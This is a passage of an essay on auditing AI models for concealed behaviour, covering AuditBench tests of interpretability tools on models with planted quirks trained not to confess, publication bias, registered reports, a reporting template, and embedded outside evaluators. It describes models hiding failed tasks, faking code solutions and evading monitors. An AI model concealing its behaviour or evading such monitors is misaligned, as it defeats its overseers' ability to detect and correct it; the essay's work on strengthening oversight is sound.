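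The three most successful tools did not use the model's internals. The five interpretability tools were SAEs, an activation verbalizer, two kinds of steering, and the logit lens, which translates activations from the middle of the network into words. Their effect depended on how the researchers had trained the target model. On the easiest group of models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On a second group they made almost no difference, and on the two groups with the stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by 3.5 and 3.8 percentage points. Each group contains 14 models, so the average effect across all four groups is close to zero.

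The tools varied widely around that average. Steering towards honesty lowered it so much that, without it, the other four tools would have raised the success rate by roughly three points. The verbalizer and the other kind of steering helped most, each beating ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. SAEs and the logit lens helped little overall.

SAEs helped in some cases. In the easiest group, the agent found a tendency to criticise proposed laws on AI in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with SAEs. The SAEs helped because features for AI governance and regulation prompted the agent to ask about those subjects. It found the tendency in 14 of 16 runs with the verbalizer, and in 15 with each of two tools that use only the model's text. For another behaviour, giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, no interpretability tool helped, but having the model write the user's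 messages led the agent to the answer in nearly every run.

The agent caused some of the failures. For the models that faked programming solutions, the SAE produced features about the formats of competitive programming problems, a good clue. But the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested whether the models faked solutions. The agent was Haiku 4.5, a small, inexpensive model, and a better investigator might have made the connection. Human researchers who write system cards may get more out of the same tools.

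The success rates also don't directly measure the chance that a real search would find a real problem. The agent knew that a behaviour had been planted and had ten guesses, whereas a developer examining a new model doesn't know whether there is anything to find. Sheshadri and colleagues add that planted behaviours may be easier to detect than natural ones, because narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model's representations. On the other hand, they had trained these models not to confess.

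### Which error is better documented

Studies with known answers document misses better than false detections. AI agents failed to find most of the behaviours planted in AuditBench unless they had one of the best tools. No tool in Donnelly and colleagues' comparison reliably detected when a model recognised that it was being tested, and Google DeepMind found that probes on a few SAE features missed harmful requests. Given these results, a published search that found nothing offers little reassurance, although the results don't show that the models in such searches were hiding anything.

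The experiments with random networks prove that false detections can happen, even when a label scores highly. But they don't measure how often a search for concealment would report it in a model that conceals nothing. AuditBench doesn't either, because each of its models has a planted behaviour. Its only hint about this rate is that models steered towards honesty often admitted to misconduct they had not been trained for, and the agent wasted time on these false leads.

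To measure the rate of false detections, researchers would have to run the same searches on models they knew lacked the property. Such models are harder to make than models with a planted flaw. Even an ordinary Llama model has its own quirks, so an agent that reports something nobody planted may be right.

The studies of failure have also been through selection. All of them were made public, so negative results about tools can reach the record. Researchers have reason to test well-known methods, because showing that one fails is as novel as showing that it works. The full title of DeLeeuw and colleagues' paper ends with "Our Current Safety Tools Are Blind", a negative result that makes an alarming headline. People who build a benchmark also have reason to make it hard, because one that existing tools already solve is of little use for improving them. The published rates of misses may therefore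 be somewhat too high.

AuditBench is less open to suspicion of selective reporting than most papers. Several of its authors work at Anthropic, which relies on SAEs and verbalizers in its system cards, and they still reported that tools without access to the model's internals did better.

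## Which records would tell the explanations apart

A complete log of a developer's interpretability work would list every search of a model's internals, including those that found nothing, and every flag that someone dismissed. No developer seems to have published one. The contents of such a log would differ under each of the three explanations.

If alarming findings are over-represented, complete logs will show many unpublished null searches and dismissed flags. In the earlier example, 1,000 searches produced 220 detections and 780 null results. If researchers publish 80% of the detections and 10% of the null results, 44 detections and 702 null results remain unpublished. If reassuring findings are over-represented, the unpublished part of the log will contain many more alarming findings. Companies that publish 20% of the detections and 80% of the null results leave 176 detections and 156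 null results unpublished. If neither is over-represented, the log will contain detections and null results in about the same proportions as the published record.

A log can't include problems that the developer missed or never looked for. If reassuring findings are over-represented, outsiders with the same access as employees should also find problems that the developer did not report. The developer withheld any that are in its log, but it may have missed the others because it searched less well. Evaluators should keep complete logs too, because a team that spends months inside a company has its own reasons to report a discovery.

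Dismissed flags are harder to interpret because they may have been false alarms or real problems that researchers explained away. To find out, a developer could mix dismissed flags with accepted ones and ask outsiders to judge each one without knowing which it was, much as auditing games test investigators on models whose properties they don't know. The comparison should also separate mild findings from serious ones, since a company could publish nearly all of the mild ones and hold back the worst.

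A log that matched the published record would still not prove that models are as bad as they appear in it. The researchers may have started with transcripts known to contain misconduct, or used a method that often gives false positives. The log would also have to record how they chose their transcripts and how the method performed on cases where the answer was known.

### Registered reports

Some journals prevent results from influencing publication by accepting studies before anyone knows the results. *The past, present, and future of Registered Reports* (Chambers and Tzavella, 2022) describes the process. Authors submit their question, methods and analysis plan before carrying out the study. If the reviewers approve, the journal commits to publishing the paper whatever the outcome, provided the authors follow the plan and draw conclusions that fit the evidence. Reviewers of the finished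 paper can't reject it because they dislike the result or have second thoughts about the method. Authors may add unplanned analyses if they label them clearly.

In 2021 the psychologists Scheel, Schijen and Lakens compared 152 ordinary psychology papers with 71 registered reports. According to *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports had positive results. If both groups had tested equally plausible hypotheses and selection explained the whole gap, a positive result would have been about 30 times as likely as a negative one to be published.

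That assumption is doubtful. Chambers and Tzavella point out that authors who are sure of publication may test riskier hypotheses, and that the format may attract people who already reported their results carefully. Only about half of the hypotheses in registered reports come from original studies, and researchers may choose to replicate a finding because they doubt it. If 70% of the ordinary studies had really come out positive, the ratio would be about 10 rather than 30. Some of the gap may also come from authors who turned null results into positive ones while writing them up, rather than from null results left unpublished.

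Registered reports would suit an interpretability search with a fixed list of concepts. Chambers and Tzavella give the example of a marine biologist who measures fish and plankton to assess an ecosystem. The biologist has no hypothesis but can still state in advance what to measure, how to analyse it and which outcomes will lead to which conclusions. A team looking for concealment could do the same. It could also name a check that the method must pass, such as finding concealment in a model organism. Journals can reject a finished registered report that fails such a check, so a null result from a method that doesn't work need not be published as evidence that concealment is absent.

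Much interpretability work is exploratory, though, and registered reports are not designed for that. Researchers often can't name a feature before they find it. Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, suggest that machine learning researchers could register their method of selection instead, or explore first and keep the exploration separate from later tests. An interpretability team might explore half of its transcripts, register the features it found, and test them on the other half.

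Reviewing the plan also typically adds several months, while Anthropic published its cards for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview two months apart. In a faster variant, authors finish the study first and reviewers judge the methods without seeing the results. Authors can still choose which analyses to submit, though. *Reproducibility* notes that AI research venues don't require authors to register experiments in advance, and that workshops for registered studies at NeurIPS, a leading conference, drew few submissions in 2020 and 2021 compared with the main event.

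System cards have no journal editor to make the commitment. A developer could get some of the same benefit by giving its search plan to an outside body before the search and promising to publish the outcome. Readers would also need to see the plan. In 2018, half of the 70 journals that had permanently adopted registered reports did not require authors to make the accepted plan public, so readers of those journals could not always check whether authors had followed it.

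### Continuous reviewing and Evaluation Cards

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, want interpretability research to remain under review after publication. They cite two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory accounts of how a network produced the same behaviour. A third study later showed that each was partly right, and that differences in method had made direct comparison impossible.

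They propose an online platform where researchers would post replications, negative results, criticisms and partial results, and revise them at any time. Practices that proved useful there would become guidelines. Early examples include testing a claim on random data instead of hand-picked cases, running the method on random networks, and checking how often a feature stays inactive when its concept is present. Another part of the system would track the evidence and assumptions behind each claim, so readers could see which other claims are in doubt when one result fails.

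Such a platform would have suited Google DeepMind's disappointing results with SAEs. It could also host the systematic replications needed to estimate the field's publication bias, but only if contributors chose findings by a fixed rule and posted every outcome. If people replicated only the famous findings they distrusted, the platform would have its own selection effect. It would be most useful for open models, because outsiders still could not repeat a search on Claude, and developers would not have to post their unpublished searches.

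*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) addresses gaps in the reports that developers and others publish. It presents software that combines published test results with information about the tests and models. For each result, the software shows whether the settings needed to repeat the test are missing, how complete the documentation is, who reported the result, and whether it is comparable with others.

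An analysis of about 102,000 results from 5,816 models found that at least one basic setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and measure. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and test, all the results came from a single party. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than 5% about half the time.

These figures cover benchmarks, which score models on set tasks. A search for concealment in a model's activations does not obviously fit this scheme, although a tool's score on AuditBench might. The software could be extended to show that a card gives no threshold or number of transcripts, and that only the developer has reported a result, but it could not detect a search that has no public record. Reuel and colleagues deliberately leave pre-test commitments to registration systems, because their cards draw on what is likely to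 appear in published documents.

### A minimum record of one search

Biologists have long had minimum reporting rules for microarray experiments, which measure the activity of many genes at once. Similar rules for searches of a model's internals could be short. The table below shows what they might require, with an invented example of a team looking for signs that a model hides failed tasks.

| Item | Invented example |
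|---|---|
| Concepts searched | Hiding a failed task, using 12 SAE features chosen before the search |
| Model version | The version released to the public |
| Threshold | A level that 1% of calibration transcripts exceed on at least one of the 12 features |
| Transcripts scanned | 20,000, drawn at random from internal coding work |
| Flagged | 240 |
| Dismissed by software | 180, mostly cases in which the model was reading about concealment |
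| Reviewed by people | The other 60, of which 6 showed concealment, and a random 30 of the dismissed transcripts, of which 1 did |
| Controls | 12 unrelated features, with an equivalent threshold, flagged 210 transcripts |
| Score on a known case | Flagged 35 of 50 transcripts in which a model organism hid a failure, and 6 of 500 in which it did not |

Without the table, the team could truthfully report either that reviewers found concealment in 1 in 10 of the transcripts the software passed on to them, or that they confirmed it in about 1 in 2,900 of all transcripts scanned. The table lets readers make a better estimate. If 1 in 30 of the dismissed transcripts showed concealment, the software probably discarded about 6 cases, bringing the total among the flagged transcripts to 12. The method catches 70% of known cases, so the 20,000 transcripts may contain about 17 cases, or 1 in 1,200.

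This estimate is rough. One case in a sample of 30 is compatible with anything from almost none to about 30 cases among the 180, and the method may do worse on real concealment than on planted cases. But readers can see where the uncertainty comes from, and that the 240 flags mean little by themselves, since unrelated features produced nearly as many.

Testing the method on a known case matters most when a team finds nothing. Without that test, the result belongs in what *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* calls the ambiguous category, along with other negative results that may only reflect a flaw in the method.

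### What outside evaluators can see and publish

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to "embedded evaluators", outside researchers who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence". Sources told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

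Anthropic's terms with METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from AI, came out ten days later. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have roughly the same access as the company's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can dispute these publicly without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have weaker rights, and those in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need approval to publish.

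It is less clear whether METR can run its own searches of Claude's activations. Access similar to a risk team's may well include the tools for this, but Anthropic does not share the model's architecture by default. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, if the stakes justify it.

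OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the four assessors. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse the internals of models during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks much like contract work. Goodfire's promise to publish doesn't mean it is free to do so without OpenAI's approval, or that it will report searches that find nothing.

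Apollo's terms are more detailed. Apollo will study whether models could covertly work against their developers, and will receive monitoring records and flagged behaviour. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

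METR's work at OpenAI comes close to testing whether developers miss or leave out problems, at least in behaviour. METR will look for misconduct in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed, and will have access to the monitoring records. But OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than METR proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, also reports that OpenAI will choose which staff Apollo can speak with. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman promised.

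By late November 2026, some outsiders could examine model internals and some could publish without approval, but no evaluator clearly had both rights. Illinois law will require outside audits from 2028. Their usefulness for detecting selection will depend on whether auditors can see activations and unpublished searches, and whether the public can see what the auditors report.

Outside reviewers have already published unwelcome conclusions. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. In October METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. Neither project was about model internals.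 The second was meant to find vulnerabilities, so it doesn't show that OpenAI had concealed any.

Evaluators can also introduce selection. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which companies received the draft as a notice and not for approval. But METR offered them a "silent exit option", which apparently let a company withdraw without the public knowing. METR also acknowledges that needing good relations with companies affected its judgment, for example by making it slower to contest redactions. Financial ties can have a similar influence. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for an evaluation by Accenture, and that the two companies already run a joint business group.

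### Cost, confidentiality and false comfort

Full disclosure would take time that researchers could spend on new work. Most of the counts in the table should take little effort, because the software that flags transcripts can also count them. Controls and known cases take more work, but a team can reuse them when it applies the same tools to the same model. Human review takes the most work. The outsiders who investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face incident had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Reviewing a random sample of dismissed flags, like the 30 in the example, would be a manageable compromise.

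Developers also fear that evaluators will carry trade secrets to rivals. This is a serious objection for interpretability, since a description of a model's internals may reveal how the company built it. A list of monitored concepts might also help someone evade the monitor. But publishing the number of transcripts scanned or dismissed would reveal very little, and an outsider can check the rest in private. For example, Anthropic gave METR (2026) the unredacted version of its report on sabotage risk from Opus 4.6, and METR publicly assessed the redactions and the reasons for them. This works only if the developer can't control what the outsider says about the redactions. Google exercised that kind of control over its researchers' papers in 2020.

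The remaining worry is that routine null results would look like safety guarantees. A developer could pad its reports with searches for things nobody expected to find. Lan and colleagues warn of a similar false sense of rigour when a study passes a checklist. Developers can reduce the risk by stating how common the property could still be. Suppose a procedure that catches 70% of cases finds none in 20,000 random transcripts. At 95% confidence, the true rate could be as high as 3 / (20,000 × 0.7), or about 1 in 4,700. At that rate, a model with a million conversations a day might hide something in more than 200 of them. If the procedure caught only 10% of cases, the upper limit would be about 1 in 670. Headlines would probably omit that these limits apply only to transcripts like those in the sample and to forms of concealment the method can recognise.
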